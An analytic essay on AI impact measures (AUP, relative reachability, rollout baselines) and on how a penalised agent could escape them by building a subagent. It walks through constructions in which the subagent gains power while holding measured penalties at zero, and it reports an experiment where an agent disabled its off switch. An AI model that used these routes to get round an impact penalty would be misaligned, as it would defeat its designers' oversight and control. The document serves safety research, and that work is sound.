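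This restriction is much weaker than the one on A, as a small change to the reward shows. If a robot earns $R'$ only by staying on the red button for an odd number of turns, SA can walk straight down the short corridor, stop on the button for one extra turn, and continue. It never earns $R'$, so A gains nothing by waiting for SA and A's value doesn't rise.

A would be penalized for making the same journey with the same extra turn. The formula measures how much $R'$ A would get if it pursued $R'$, and such an A would not spoil its reward by waiting a second turn. A's value therefore rises with every step towards the button, whatever A intends to do when it gets there. To avoid the penalty, A must not become *able* to increase the reward, whereas SA only has to avoid actually increasing it.

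Armstrong applied this to his teleporter corridor in the comments under *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. Neither A nor SA is allowed to press the red button, but SA is allowed to gain the ability to teleport and A is not. SA therefore escapes the restriction the designers cared about, since they chose the red button only because it was a convenient sign of that ability.

### When the penalty covers losses

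With $f(d) = \max(-d, 0)$, A is penalized only for becoming weaker. Armstrong moves the red button again, to a spot just off the long corridor and 15 moves from A. The baseline value is $0.9^{15} = 0.206$, and A is penalized whenever it is more than 15 moves from the red button. A can take the long corridor to the blue button without being that far away.

A can build SA and send it straight to the blue button, avoiding the penalty A would have incurred by going there itself. This does not defeat the designers' purpose, which is to keep A able to press the red button. If A waits at its starting point with its legs intact, it can still press that button in 15 turns.

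To test whether the penalty still holds, Armstrong removes SA's legs. SA can now move only if A gives it its own legs, and then A can't walk to the red button. If SA is independent, meaning that it follows its program and takes no orders, A's value then depends entirely on whether SA will press the red button within 15 turns.

If SA doesn't press the button in time, A's value falls below 0.206 and A is penalized. Having SA wait beside the button doesn't help, because A without legs can't make SA take the last step. If SA does press the button in time, A's value doesn't fall below 0.206 until then, but the button works only once. After that nobody can earn $R$ again, so A's value is zero while the baseline value is still 0.206, and A is penalized 0.206 on every remaining turn. Over an unlimited episode at $\gamma = 0.9$, these penalties total 2.06 when discounted to the turn when they begin,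 about twice the full reward for the task.

An SA that takes orders avoids all this. Even without legs, A keeps the same value as long as it could order SA onto the red button within 15 turns, even if it never does. But SA must stay close enough to carry out the order, so it has to reach the blue button by the long corridor, which passes the red button. A could have walked that way itself before it gave up its legs, so it gains nothing by using SA.

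A penalty on gains therefore rewards A for letting go of SA, and a penalty on losses rewards it for keeping command.

### Why the direction of the penalty matters

Armstrong also proves that these results don't depend on the layout of a gridworld, by comparing A's excess power with the excess power of A and SA together.

Let $v_k(s, [\pi_A, \pi_{SA}])$ be the expected amount of $k$ if A follows the policy $\pi_A$ and SA follows $\pi_{SA}$, starting from state $s$. As before, $k$ is whatever the designers track. SA's program is a rule $\sigma$ that gives SA a policy for each policy A might follow. The baseline value $V_k(s'_t)$ is a fixed number because A can no longer influence it.

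**Step 1.** A's excess power is what A could achieve if it pursued $k$ while SA kept to its program, minus the baseline value:

$$P_k^{A} = \max_{\pi_A} v_k\big(s_t, [\pi_A, \sigma(\pi_A)]\big) - V_k(s'_t).$$

**Step 2.** The excess power of the pair is what they could achieve if both pursued $k$:

$$P_k^{A,SA} = \max_{\pi_A,\,\pi_{SA}} v_k\big(s_t, [\pi_A, \pi_{SA}]\big) - V_k(s'_t).$$

**Step 3.** The pair's excess power is at least as large as A's. The maximum in step 2 ranges over every policy for SA, including the policy $\sigma(\pi_A)$ that its program would give it, so $P_k^{A,SA} \ge P_k^{A}$.

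**Step 4.** Suppose $f$ punishes losses. More power then never means a larger penalty, so $f(P_k^{A,SA}) \le f(P_k^{A})$ for every $k$. Write $D_A^-$ for the penalty A actually pays and $D_{A,SA}^-$ for the penalty that would result from counting the pair's power. Adding up the terms, with weights that are never negative, gives

$$D_{A,SA}^- \le D_A^-.$$

Designers who keep A's penalty small therefore keep the pair's small too, even if they don't know that SA exists. The formula may even be too strict. When A hands over its legs to an independent SA, the two could still press the red button in 15 turns if they cooperated, so the pair has lost nothing, but A's penalty is 0.206.

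**Step 5.** Suppose $f$ punishes gains. The inequality now runs the other way, $D_{A,SA}^+ \ge D_A^+$, and a small penalty for A says nothing about how powerful the pair is. One restriction survives. Whatever policy A really follows is among those that the maximum in step 1 ranges over, so

$$v_k\big(s_t, [\pi_A, \sigma(\pi_A)]\big) - V_k(s'_t) \le P_k^{A}$$

holds for the real $\pi_A$ too. If $d_A^+$ is the penalty computed from the left-hand side, then $d_A^+ \le D_A^+$. The penalty still limits how much of $k$ the two agents will actually bring about, but not how much they could.

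In the first gridworld, when SA stands beside the red button and A is at its starting point, the three quantities are as follows:

| What happens from here | Amount of $R$ | Minus the baseline of 0.430 |
|---|---|---|
| A pursues $R$ and SA keeps to its program | 0.430 | 0 |
| A and SA both pursue $R$ | 0.900 | 0.470 |
| A and SA do what they really will do | 0 | −0.430 |

A penalty on gains uses the first row and comes to zero. The designers want it to use the second row, where it would be 0.470. Of those other two rows, the penalty constrains only the third, and SA easily satisfies that constraint by never pressing the red button.

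**Step 6.** AUP takes the absolute value, which is the sum of the two halves: $|d| = \max(d, 0) + \max(-d, 0)$. Its penalty therefore limits both things at once:

$$d_A^+ + D_{A,SA}^- \le D_A^{AUP}.$$

Under AUP, A and SA together can't become too weak to achieve the auxiliary rewards or actually achieve too much of them, but they can still become very powerful.

Step 4 holds whichever baseline the designers use, but under the stepwise baseline its inequality doesn't stop SA from defeating a penalty on losses. If SA smashes the red button while A does the noop, A's value drops to zero in both the actual state and the baseline state. The inequality then guarantees only that A and SA together are no weaker than A would be in a world where SA has already smashed the button. Under the inaction baseline, the comparison is with a world where the button is intact.

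### Satisfying both halves of AUP

The two halves conflict, because one favours an SA that A doesn't control and the other favours an SA that A does control. Armstrong thinks A can usually satisfy both. For example, if $R$ were the amount of cash in his pocket, he could keep $R$ low by spending or dropping the money, while carrying a bank card that would let him draw more at any time.

In the gridworld, suppose A started eight moves from the red button and only SA can move. SA can commit to pressing the button if A orders it to, and to taking exactly eight turns to do so. If SA is three moves away when it gets the order, it waits five turns first. A never gives the order, so SA never presses the button. As long as SA stays within eight moves of the button, A's value is exactly $0.9^8$, the same as the baseline.

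In Armstrong's general version, SA disables A, with A's help, until A can only take the noop or request that SA increase some $k$. For every $k$, SA must be programmed so that it doesn't bring the expected amount of $k$ above the baseline value while A stays silent, but can bring it at least up to that value if A makes the request. A would then pursue $k$ by making the request, so the request determines A's measured ability. Under a two-sided penalty, SA must also stop at exactly the baseline value, since overshooting would count as a gain. If SA stops there, every term of the penalty is zero, and A can stay silent for the rest of the episode.

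A limit of eight moves seriously restricts an SA that walks. In the corridor of *Appendix*, an SA that has learnt to teleport can reach the red button in one turn from anywhere, so it can keep the same kind of promise and still go wherever it likes. According to the post, the teleporter trick also works under the inaction baseline. The lower half of AUP, which is meant to stop A from losing abilities, therefore restricts SA less as SA becomes more powerful.

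The upper half may not restrict SA much either. Armstrong compares this restriction to the twenty billion questions proposal, whose variables were chosen so that any expansion by the AI would disturb some of them. Auxiliary rewards need not have this property. He thinks SA could probably become very powerful without noticeably increasing any of these rewards, and could then take full control of the quantities they measure.

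In a comment on *Appendix*, Armstrong described SA as having the same objective as A, including the penalty, except that the penalty refers to A's abilities and not SA's own. SA can therefore raise or lower A's abilities to keep the penalty small, and pursue $R_0$ with the rest of its effort. A reader questioned whether SA would have this freedom, since weakening A should bring a large penalty unless SA could reverse it. The reply was a link to another post, with the remark that SA seems to need no restriction except on the first action. That fits the stepwise baseline, but the reader's worry is still fair under the inaction baseline, where A keeps incurring a penalty for a loss until someone reverses it, so SA must have its promise in place before it dismantles A.

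For the same reason, A has to be more careful about the construction. Suppose building SA uses up a scarce part and lowers A's average ability by 0.01. With $\lambda = 1$ and no scaling, A is penalized 0.01 once under the stepwise baseline, but 0.01 every turn under the inaction baseline. The discounted total under the inaction baseline is 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 2.5 at $\gamma = 0.996$, which is more than the task is worth. SA can end the penalty by replacing the part or helping A in some other way, but it has to do so soon. If the world changes by itself, the baseline values change too, and SA has to keep A's abilities in line with them. Armstrong admits that the argument is less tidy for the inaction baseline, and that a changing world could make a suitable SA easier or harder to build.

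### The two summary tables

This table combines the two that Armstrong ends with, one for types of measure and one for named proposals. The column on whether A could build SA refers to the inaction baseline.

| Type of measure | Armstrong's example | Could A build SA? | Does SA neutralise the penalty under the stepwise baseline? | And under the inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-indexical | Twenty billion questions | Yes | Yes | No |
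| Indexical, penalises losses | Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Indexical, penalises gains | AUP, which also penalises losses | Probably | Yes | Mostly |

The "mostly" is needed because SA still can't achieve the auxiliary rewards themselves, and the "probably" because SA has to meet many conditions at once when there are many auxiliary rewards and the penalty covers both gains and losses. Armstrong is optimistic about A's chances mainly because he found working programs for some cases himself, and an intelligent SA should be able to balance more conditions than he can. He has no proof that a suitable SA exists for every large set of rewards.

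The last two rows differ because of $f$, not because one measure tracks states and the other tracks rewards. Krakovna and colleagues treat $f$ as a free choice, and their experiments include relative reachability with the absolute value and AUP that penalizes only losses. By Armstrong's proof, SA could avoid the penalty for gains in this version of relative reachability, just as it does in ordinary AUP, and the losses-only AUP would constrain SA as well as ordinary relative reachability does.

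Armstrong nevertheless thinks that SA undermines the spirit of AUP more than that of relative reachability. Turner and colleagues wanted to control an agent by limiting its power, and SA gets round most of that limit. Relative reachability was meant to prevent side effects by ensuring that the agent could still reach many states, and SA doesn't get round that. He would have preferred the opposite result, because a designer who wants low impact has more to fear from an agent that is too powerful than from one that is too weak.

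Would designers then do better to drop the penalty on gains? An experiment by Krakovna and colleagues suggests that they would lose something important. They trained a simple learning agent in the off-switch world of Turner and colleagues. Under the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty covered losses only, and left it alone when the penalty covered gains as well. This was true of both relative reachability and AUP. (They note that the result doesn't carry over to another test world, where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.)

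But the penalty on gains, which keeps A from disabling the switch, is also the part that SA can evade. If A could build an independent SA that the switch doesn't control, A could let itself be switched off, exactly as in the baseline, and leave SA running. This would benefit A only if $R_0$ still counted what happens after A's shutdown. It could not do so in the experiment, because shutdown ended the episode.

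The inaction baseline can also lead to offsetting. In the test world with the vase on a conveyor belt, the agent put the vase back on the belt under every penalty that used the absolute value. Undiscounted relative reachability with a penalty on losses avoided this, because taking the vase off the belt is reversible and so incurs no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues list this measure with the inaction baseline among the combinations that did best across their three tests for side effects. It also gets a "no" in Armstrong's table, but it is one of the versions under which the agent disabled the off switch.

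### Power that keeps every state within reach

The "no" for relative reachability needs a further qualification from Naiff and Goel. They accept that a subagent doesn't directly break a measure based on reachability, but the subagent does let A gain power, and they argue that this alone breaks the measure. A powerful enough agent has so many actions open to it that it can do something drastic and still achieve its goals afterwards.

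In the three-vase example, if SA breaks all the vases and nobody can mend them, the undiscounted penalty is 7/8. But if SA becomes capable enough to make three identical vases, and would do so if A asked, all eight states are reachable again. The penalty is then zero, even though every vase is broken and A has no intention of asking. Discounting raises the penalty only slightly. With a reachability discount of 0.99 and ten turns to make the vases, the reachability of the state in which all three are whole falls from 1 to 0.904, a loss of 0.096. The loss on that state would be 1 if SA couldn't replace the vases.

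SA can't do this if it is fully independent, because a vase that only SA could replace, and wouldn't replace for A, is out of A's reach. It needs the same unused promise that the legless A relied on. A may not need SA at all, because a penalty on losses doesn't discourage A from gaining power. A could acquire the ability to make vases itself and then break as many as it liked.

Armstrong's "no" still correctly answers the question in his table, since SA doesn't let the pair become weaker than the penalty allows. But relative reachability prevents side effects only because a weak agent can't undo most of the damage it does. As SA becomes more powerful, there are more kinds of damage it could undo if A asked, and the penalty stops covering them whether or not anyone ever undoes them.

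## The reply that look-ahead and well-chosen auxiliary rewards penalise the subagent

In the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Krakovna argues that we can learn little about subagents from the stepwise results, because without rollouts that baseline misses every delayed effect, such as damage an SA does ten turns after A switches it on. She therefore turns to the baseline with inaction rollouts.

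### What a rollout catches

Krakovna gave two reasons why rollouts would miss SA in the teleporter corridor of *Appendix*. The auxiliary reward $R$ is given only when A itself is on the red button, and SA goes to the blue button and never to the red one. If both change, the rollout detects SA.

Suppose $R$ pays $\Omega$ when any robot is on the red button, and SA's program sends it there. SA needs three turns, exactly as long as A would need. Just after A starts SA, $V_R$ is therefore $0.729\,\Omega$, the same as without SA, and a one-turn comparison finds no difference. But during a rollout SA keeps moving while A does nothing:

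| Noops so far | $V_R$ if A built SA | $V_R$ if A did nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.729\,\Omega$ | $0.729\,\Omega$ | 0 |
| 1 | $0.810\,\Omega$ | $0.729\,\Omega$ | $0.081\,\Omega$ |
| 2 | $0.900\,\Omega$ | $0.729\,\Omega$ | $0.171\,\Omega$ |
| 3 | $\Omega$ | $0.729\,\Omega$ | $0.271\,\Omega$ |

Weighted by the rollout formula, these four rows add up to $0.041\,\Omega$. If $\Omega$ is 100 and $\lambda$ is 1, A incurs a penalty of 4.1 for building SA, while the whole task is worth at most 1.

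An SA that stays off the red button still avoids the penalty, even if $R$ rewards any robot for being on the button. Krakovna concludes that A can build a subagent without penalty only if the subagent achieves none of the auxiliary rewards. She thinks this limits the problem, since the designers choose those rewards.

### An inaction baseline that starts late

Armstrong agreed that rollouts change the result, and he described the change precisely. Once SA is running, A does nothing for the rest of the episode, so the rollout that follows the building of SA is what will really happen. The other rollout shows the world as it would be had A done nothing from that turn on. Comparing the two amounts to using an inaction baseline that starts on the turn when A builds SA. (A has slightly more control than under a true inaction baseline, because its earlier actions have already shaped the world used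 for comparison.)

SA then faces the usual restrictions of the inaction baseline. It must not bring about the auxiliary rewards, but it may acquire the power to do so.

The two baselines penalise the same things by different amounts. The inaction baseline penalises a lasting change on every turn, whereas the rollout formula takes a weighted average over future turns and penalises A once. Designers would need a much larger $\lambda$ with the rollout formula to get the same deterrent.

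Averaging also lets gains and losses cancel. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an SA that raises an ability by 0.09 on one turn and lowers it by 0.10 on the next leaves the average unchanged. Armstrong's post *(In)action rollouts* includes a stricter formula that prevents this by applying $f$ to each turn's difference before adding up the results.

### A reward for being in any other state

If SA has to avoid the auxiliary rewards, designers can look for a reward that no active SA could avoid. Krakovna's example is a reward for reaching any state except the one before A built SA. In a world where nothing else moves, the rollout consists of that one state if A does nothing, but contains at least one other state if A builds SA, so A incurs a penalty for building it.

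Suppose the excluded state is the starting state $s_0$, and A can build SA in one action. Let $V(s) = \gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of turns A needs to get the world into any state other than $s_0$. From $s_0$, A needs one turn because any step leaves $s_0$, so $V(s_0) = 0.9$ when $\gamma = 0.9$. In every other state, $V$ is 1.

| Noops so far | World if A built SA | $V$ | World if A did nothing | $V$ |
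|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | SA stands beside A | 1 | $s_0$ | 0.9 |
| 1 | SA is one square away | 1 | $s_0$ | 0.9 |
| 2 | SA is two squares away | 1 | $s_0$ | 0.9 |
| 3 | SA is three squares away | 1 | $s_0$ | 0.9 |

The difference is 0.1 in every row. These four turns contribute 0.034 to the penalty, and the full rollout brings it to 0.1.

No program for SA can reduce this penalty to zero. Even if SA took itself apart after one turn and put every part back where A found it, there would still be a difference in the first row, and A would incur a penalty of $(1-\gamma)^2 = 0.01$ for an SA that had done nothing useful. Armstrong's general construction requires SA to hinder A by exactly as much as it helps, which is impossible here because the reward is achieved as soon as SA exists. Krakovna's reply therefore refutes the claim that A can always build SA without penalty.

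Armstrong objected that such a reward requires designers to identify what a subagent is in general, which he suspects is an unsolvable problem. Krakovna answered that designers only need to recognise the state before A builds SA, "i.e. the starting state", and don't need to tell the other states apart. She is right that her reward doesn't define a subagent, and it would work just as well against Armstrong's rolling boulder.

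But the starting state is the state before A builds SA only if A begins building at once. If A takes one step first, it incurs a penalty of 0.1 for that step, and the world is then away from $s_0$ whether or not A builds SA. Under the stepwise baseline, this reward then adds nothing to the penalty for building.

Designers could repair this by using one such reward for each state $x$, given in every state except $x$. If the world changes only when A acts, and never returns to a state it has left, A then incurs a penalty of $2(1-\gamma)/|S|$ on any turn when it changes something. Half of this penalty comes from a gain in reward, because A has already left the old state, and half from a loss, because A would now have to leave the new one.

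However, the repaired penalty treats all changes alike. A incurs the same penalty for switching SA on as for taking one step, even if SA then rebuilds the whole world. In the corridor, walking to the button takes 30 turns and building SA takes 10, so the walk incurs three times as much penalty before discounting.

### Cheaper than the other plans

Armstrong's other answer was that showing A incurs a penalty for building SA isn't enough, because that penalty must also be larger than the one for not building SA. Doing nothing for ever will always have a lower penalty, but designers want the task done, so they will set $\lambda$ low enough to make some useful plan worthwhile. Armstrong argued that building SA may have a lower penalty than any safe way of doing the task, because an intelligent SA can adjust A's measured abilities much more finely than A could by ordinary actions.

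The following figures are invented to show what this would mean:

| Plan | Task reward | Penalty before weighting | Net at $\lambda = 1$ | Net at $\lambda = 2$ | Net at $\lambda = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A does the task itself | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| A builds SA | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

At $\lambda = 4$ the agent does nothing. If designers follow the procedure that Naiff and Goel describe and lower $\lambda$ until the agent completes the task, this happens just below 3.33, and the agent completes it by building SA, which is the plan the designers wanted to prevent. Doing the task itself is better for the agent than doing nothing only when $\lambda$ is below 1.67, and building SA is better than doing the task itself at every positive $\lambda$.

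If the penalties in the table were swapped, A would do the task itself, and the penalty would have worked as intended. Armstrong calls his version plausible but does not show that it is typical. Krakovna agreed that the comparison with other plans is necessary. She claimed only that A cannot avoid penalties by creating SA, since the rollouts will reflect whatever impact SA has.

She also gave an example that supports Armstrong, which she calls the "winding road" problem. It goes back to her 2018 paper, where Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a road so winding that a noop always leads to a crash. They worried there that the penalty would be too low. For example, the driver could spill coffee in the car without a penalty, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled it too.

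Rollouts can also make the penalty too high. At each bend A turns the wheel, and the penalty compares the result with a rollout in which the car crashes. A is far more capable in an intact car than in a wrecked one, so any measure that counts gains of ability penalises A at every bend for staying on the road. To use invented figures again, if each correction incurs a penalty of 0.2 and the road has ten bends, A incurs a total penalty of 2 for driving safely.

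If A builds an SA to drive instead, the comparison happens once, before the journey. In one rollout SA drives safely to the destination, and in the other the car stays parked. Neither contains a crash, so the penalty covers only the difference the journey makes, perhaps 0.3. A then does nothing, and SA can turn the wheel as often as it needs to. Krakovna says that creating SA effectively switches A from the stepwise baseline to the inaction baseline for the rest of the episode, which can benefit A. She regards this as a general fault of inaction rollouts that needs fixing.

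### Rollouts under a default policy

The obvious fix is to replace the noop with a sensible default, such as following the road. Krakovna and colleagues suggested this in 2018 but noted that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. In a comment on Krakovna's post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to serve as the default. Designers may need such a default anyway because, as Krakovna told the podcast AXRP (2021), doing nothing usually has a clear meaning in toy environments with a noop action, but not in the real world.

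In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong considers rollouts under any fixed policy $\pi_0$. The penalty compares what happens if A follows $\pi_0$ for some number of turns after its action and then pursues $R$. He programs SA so that, while A follows $\pi_0$, it may do anything that preserves A's ability to achieve $R$. This restriction ends as soon as A departs from $\pi_0$.

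Suppose that under $\pi_0$ A paces back and forth between two squares, while the designers still use a noop to compute the baseline state:

1. A builds SA. Both rollouts imagine that A paces, so SA protects A's ability in the imagined future, and the penalty is zero.
2. On the next turn A stands still. The baseline state also assumes that A stood still, so the actual state and the baseline state are identical, and the penalty is again zero.
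3. SA observes that A isn't pacing, and from then on it has no restrictions.

SA behaves well only in a future that A does not intend to bring about. This loophole is wider than the one under the inaction baseline, where SA must at least avoid achieving the auxiliary rewards.

The loophole depends on the designers using one policy for the baseline state and another for the rollouts. Armstrong explained in the comments that they should use the same policy for both. If they also compute the baseline state as if A had paced, standing still releases SA in one branch and leaves it restrained in the other, so A incurs a penalty for the difference. If A paces to avoid this penalty, it never releases SA. Designers who tried to solve the winding road problem by changing only the rollouts would therefore open this loophole.

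### Why a signal does not help

With ordinary inaction rollouts, $\pi_0$ is the noop, and A actually does take the noop after building SA. SA then cannot tell the real future from the imagined one, so it can never safely drop its restrictions.

Armstrong at first thought that A could get around this. *(In)action rollouts* proposed that A take some other action with almost no effect, incurring a tiny penalty, to signal to SA that A isn't following $\pi_0$. Alternatively, A might attach a message to its action without affecting the outside world. Once SA had the signal, it would be almost completely unconstrained, because its remaining obligations would concern a future that it knew was not the real one.

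Krakovna was not convinced and asked how the designers would choose the number of turns for which A follows $\pi_0$ and the reward it pursues afterwards. She also doubted that SA could hold A's value at the baseline for every reward and every rollout length unless SA did nothing. Armstrong replied that much depends on how early SA can detect which reward A is pursuing. If SA has to wait until the rollout ends, it must keep the power to control many rewards in the meantime.

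The decisive objection came from a commenter called Gurkenglas. In an early version of the fully illustrated post, A apparently spun on the spot as a signal. Gurkenglas asked whether A would be penalised for spinning, since nothing happens if A only waits, but SA goes "all over the place" if A spins and then waits.

Suppose A is eight moves from the red button, so that $V_R$ is 0.430, and a released SA would smash the button before A could reach it. If A spins, $V_R$ is zero throughout the rollout, whereas if A does a noop, SA remains restrained and $V_R$ stays at 0.430. A is therefore penalised 0.430 for spinning, even though the spin by itself changes nothing.

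The same argument applies to any signal, however small or well hidden. A signal releases SA only if it changes SA's behaviour. The two rollouts then differ by that change, and the penalty reflects every effect it has on A's measured abilities. Armstrong overlooked this in his earlier post because he counted only the direct effect of the signalling action, not SA's response to it.

He accepted the objection, corrected the post and credited Gurkenglas in a footnote. When a later reader asked how the trick could work if $\pi_0$ is the inaction policy, he confirmed that it doesn't. In the corrected account, if the baseline state and the rollouts both use noop, SA is still restricted by an inaction baseline that starts when A builds it. SA can escape these restrictions only if the rollouts follow a different policy from the one that defines the baseline state.

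SA might also try waiting until the rollout is over, but this doesn't help if the rollout runs forever. If SA stays idle for ten turns at $\gamma = 0.9$, its later effects count for only $0.9^{10} = 0.349$ as much in the penalty, but the task reward shrinks by the same factor. However, Turner and colleagues' simpler version compares the branches at only one step, so SA can escape it by staying idle until after that step. If the comparison comes ten turns later and $\gamma$ is 0.996, waiting reduces the task reward by only 4%.

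### The case for starting the baseline earlier

Krakovna later concluded that the stepwise baseline is unsatisfactory even with rollouts. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2020) describes an agent that has to open a door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts this when the agent opens the door, so the agent incurs the penalty then, whether or not it later closes the door. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, and the agent has no reason to prevent it.

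An SA that takes orders raises the same difficulty. On the turn A starts SA, it incurs a penalty for everything SA will do if left alone. After that, A has no reason to restrain SA, even if a single order would prevent most of the damage. Under AUP, giving the order could incur a further penalty, because it would change A's abilities compared with doing nothing.

Running the baseline from the start of the episode gives the agent a reason to close the door, because the vase remains intact in the baseline world, but it also brings back offsetting. Vika treats this as a trade-off and proposes changing the task reward so that the agent receives it in every state where the task remains done. An agent that put a rescued vase back on the belt would then lose reward.

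The 2020 paper adopts this baseline and gives the agent an auxiliary reward for being able to complete possible future tasks. The agent receives full credit for a task if it could finish at least as quickly as a reference agent that had followed the default policy from the start. Krakovna and colleagues show that, in a deterministic world, this reward produces the same incentives as relative reachability. Armstrong's results therefore imply that a subagent cannot neutralise it. However, like any penalty on losses alone, it does not discourage A from becoming more powerful.

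## The proposal to penalise gains in the agent's power over its own goal

Penalising only losses leaves A free to gain power, which Turner most wanted to limit. In 2020 he therefore proposed agent-reward AUP, a variant that keeps the penalty on gains but replaces the auxiliary rewards with $R_0$, A's own task reward. It penalises A for becoming better able to achieve $R_0$.

### An auxiliary reward is only a stand-in for power

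Turner bases his case for limiting power on the claim that goals that conflict with ours tend to lead to catastrophe because the best way to pursue them involves gaining power. He calls this the catastrophic convergence conjecture. If this is true, an agent with no motive to gain power has no motive to cause a catastrophe, and designers don't have to explain human values to it.

A simple auxiliary reward seems to measure power well. Suppose $R$ is 1 for every turn that A is switched on. If A gathers resources or takes over its surroundings, it can usually stay on longer, so $V_R$ rises and A incurs a penalty.

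But a clever agent can gain power without raising $V_R$. Say the designers plan to switch A off after ten turns. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $V_R$ is 6.51. If A seizes control of the building, nobody can switch it off, and $V_R$ rises to 10. Turner imagines that A also builds a machine that watches A and, if A ever starts pursuing $R$, switches it off at the planned time. $V_R$ is then 6.51 again, although A controls the building and can use it to pursue $R_0$. The machine plays the same role as SA in Armstrong's construction.

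Rohin Shah agreed with this diagnosis in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of alignment research. He wrote that an agent's ability to achieve a set of auxiliary rewards is normally a reasonable measure of its power, but that this measure fails when the agent can make itself unable to achieve those rewards while remaining able to achieve its own.

Turner's answer was to remove the stand-in. A wants power because power helps it achieve $R_0$, so the penalty should apply to A's ability to achieve $R_0$. A cannot increase that ability while holding the measured quantity fixed, because they are the same thing. (This treats $R_0$ as A's goal, which Turner later called a misconception about what rewards do in training.)

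### Four changes to the formula

Write $V_0$ and $Q_0$ for $V_{R_0}$ and $Q_{R_0}$, and $s_a$ for the state that follows action $a$. Turner counts a reward on the turn when A takes the action that earns it, so

$$Q_0(s,a) = R_0(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_0(s_a)].$$

A reward of 1 that A can collect with its next action is therefore worth 1 here, not 0.9 as in the earlier gridworlds.

Two small worlds show what each change does. In the first, A can run a machine for a turn to make a paperclip, which gives a reward of 1. A can also spend one turn upgrading the machine, after which each run gives a reward of 2. The best plan is to upgrade immediately, so $V_0 = 0.9 \times 20 = 18$ and $Q_0(s,\varnothing) = 16.2$. In the second world, A can press a button that gives a reward of 1 the first time and nothing afterwards, so $V_0 = 1$ and $Q_0(s,\varnothing) = 0.9$.

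**Use $R_0$ as the auxiliary reward.** The penalty becomes

$$\lambda\,\frac{|Q_0(s,a) - Q_0(s,\varnothing)|}{Q_0(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Running the machine is worth 17.2 and doing nothing is worth 16.2, so A incurs a penalty of $0.062\lambda$ for ordinary work that leaves its power unchanged.

Turner ignores the immediate reward and compares only what A could achieve from the next state onwards, replacing the numerator by $|\mathbb{E}[V_0(s_a)] - \mathbb{E}[V_0(s_\varnothing)]|$. With this change, running the machine carries no penalty. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if it is safe for A to grab as much reward as it can in a single turn.

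The divisor $Q_0(s,\varnothing)$ grows as A becomes more powerful, which makes the penalty smaller when designers need it most. Turner also thought that moving from 90% to 99% of the best possible score probably involves taking power away from people, although the change in value is small. He therefore divides by $V_0(s) - Q_0(s,\varnothing)$, the value A loses by doing nothing for a turn. At $\gamma = 0.996$, this raises the penalty for one step along the best path to a distant goal from about $0.004\lambda$ to $1.004\lambda$.

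The proposal drops the absolute value, so it penalises only increases in A's ability to achieve $R_0$. With the absolute value and the new divisor of 0.1, A would receive a penalty of $10\lambda$ for finishing the task, because pressing the one-off button lowers its future value from 1 to 0. Turner no longer needs the absolute value, since A already has a reason not to damage its own prospects. He also wants A to be free to follow cautious plans that give up some of its ability to achieve $R_0$.

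The final version of the objective is

$$R_0(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V_0(s_a)] - \mathbb{E}[V_0(s_\varnothing)],\,0\big)}{V_0(s) - Q_0(s,\varnothing)}.$$

If the divisor is zero, doing nothing is already one of A's best actions, and Turner's rule is that A then does nothing.

| Change made so far | Run the machine | Upgrade the machine | Press the one-off button |
|---|---|---|---|
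| Own reward as auxiliary | $0.062\lambda$ | $0.111\lambda$ | $0.111\lambda$ |
| Immediate reward ignored | 0 | $0.123\lambda$ | $1.111\lambda$ |
| Scaled by the cost of doing nothing | 0 | $1.111\lambda$ | $10\lambda$ |
| Only increases penalised | 0 | $1.111\lambda$ | 0 |

In these worlds the final version behaves as Turner intended. Running the machine forever is worth 10 and incurs no penalty, while upgrading it first is worth $18 - 1.11\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above 7.2, A keeps making paperclips and leaves the machine as it is.

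The figure of $1.11\lambda$ for the upgrade is no accident. The advantage of any action over doing nothing has two parts, one that arrives this turn and one that arrives later:

$$Q_0(s,a) - Q_0(s,\varnothing) = \big[R_0(s,a) - R_0(s,\varnothing)\big] + \gamma\big[\mathbb{E}[V_0(s_a)] - \mathbb{E}[V_0(s_\varnothing)]\big].$$

If $a$ is A's best action, the left-hand side is the divisor in Turner's formula. The penalty is then $\lambda/\gamma$ times the share of the advantage that arrives later. It is zero if the whole advantage is immediate and $\lambda/\gamma$ if the whole advantage comes later, whatever its size. Turner says the penalty is generally at most $\lambda$, which agrees with this when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

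### The upper bound on what the agent can gain

A doesn't maximise $R_0$ itself. It maximises $R_0$ minus the penalty. Could it become much better at this penalised objective while $V_0$ stays low?

Turner's answer is no. Let $p_t$ be the penalty on turn $t$ before weighting. The numerator is never negative, and the divisor is never negative because A's best action is at least as good as the noop. (Where the divisor is zero, A does nothing and incurs no penalty.) So $p_t \ge 0$, and for every policy $\pi$

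$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\sum_t \gamma^t\big(R_0 - \lambda p_t\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\sum_t \gamma^t R_0 \;\le\; V_0(s).$$

Since this holds for every policy, it holds for the best one, so $V_0^{pen}(s) \le V_0(s)$ in every state, where $V_0^{pen}(s)$ is the best attainable value of the penalised objective. Designers who keep $V_0$ low therefore also keep $V_0^{pen}$ low, and they know $R_0$ exactly because they wrote it.

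Turner thought this removed the motive for building SA. To cancel later penalties, SA would have to keep $Q_0(s,a)$ close to $Q_0(s,\varnothing)$ for everything A might do. He reasoned that this would destroy A's ability to do better at $R_0$, so A would gain nothing by building SA. He allowed that A might still build a subagent to smooth out small fluctuations in its power. Another of the main problems he saw remaining was the incentive to commit to permanent inaction as soon as possible.

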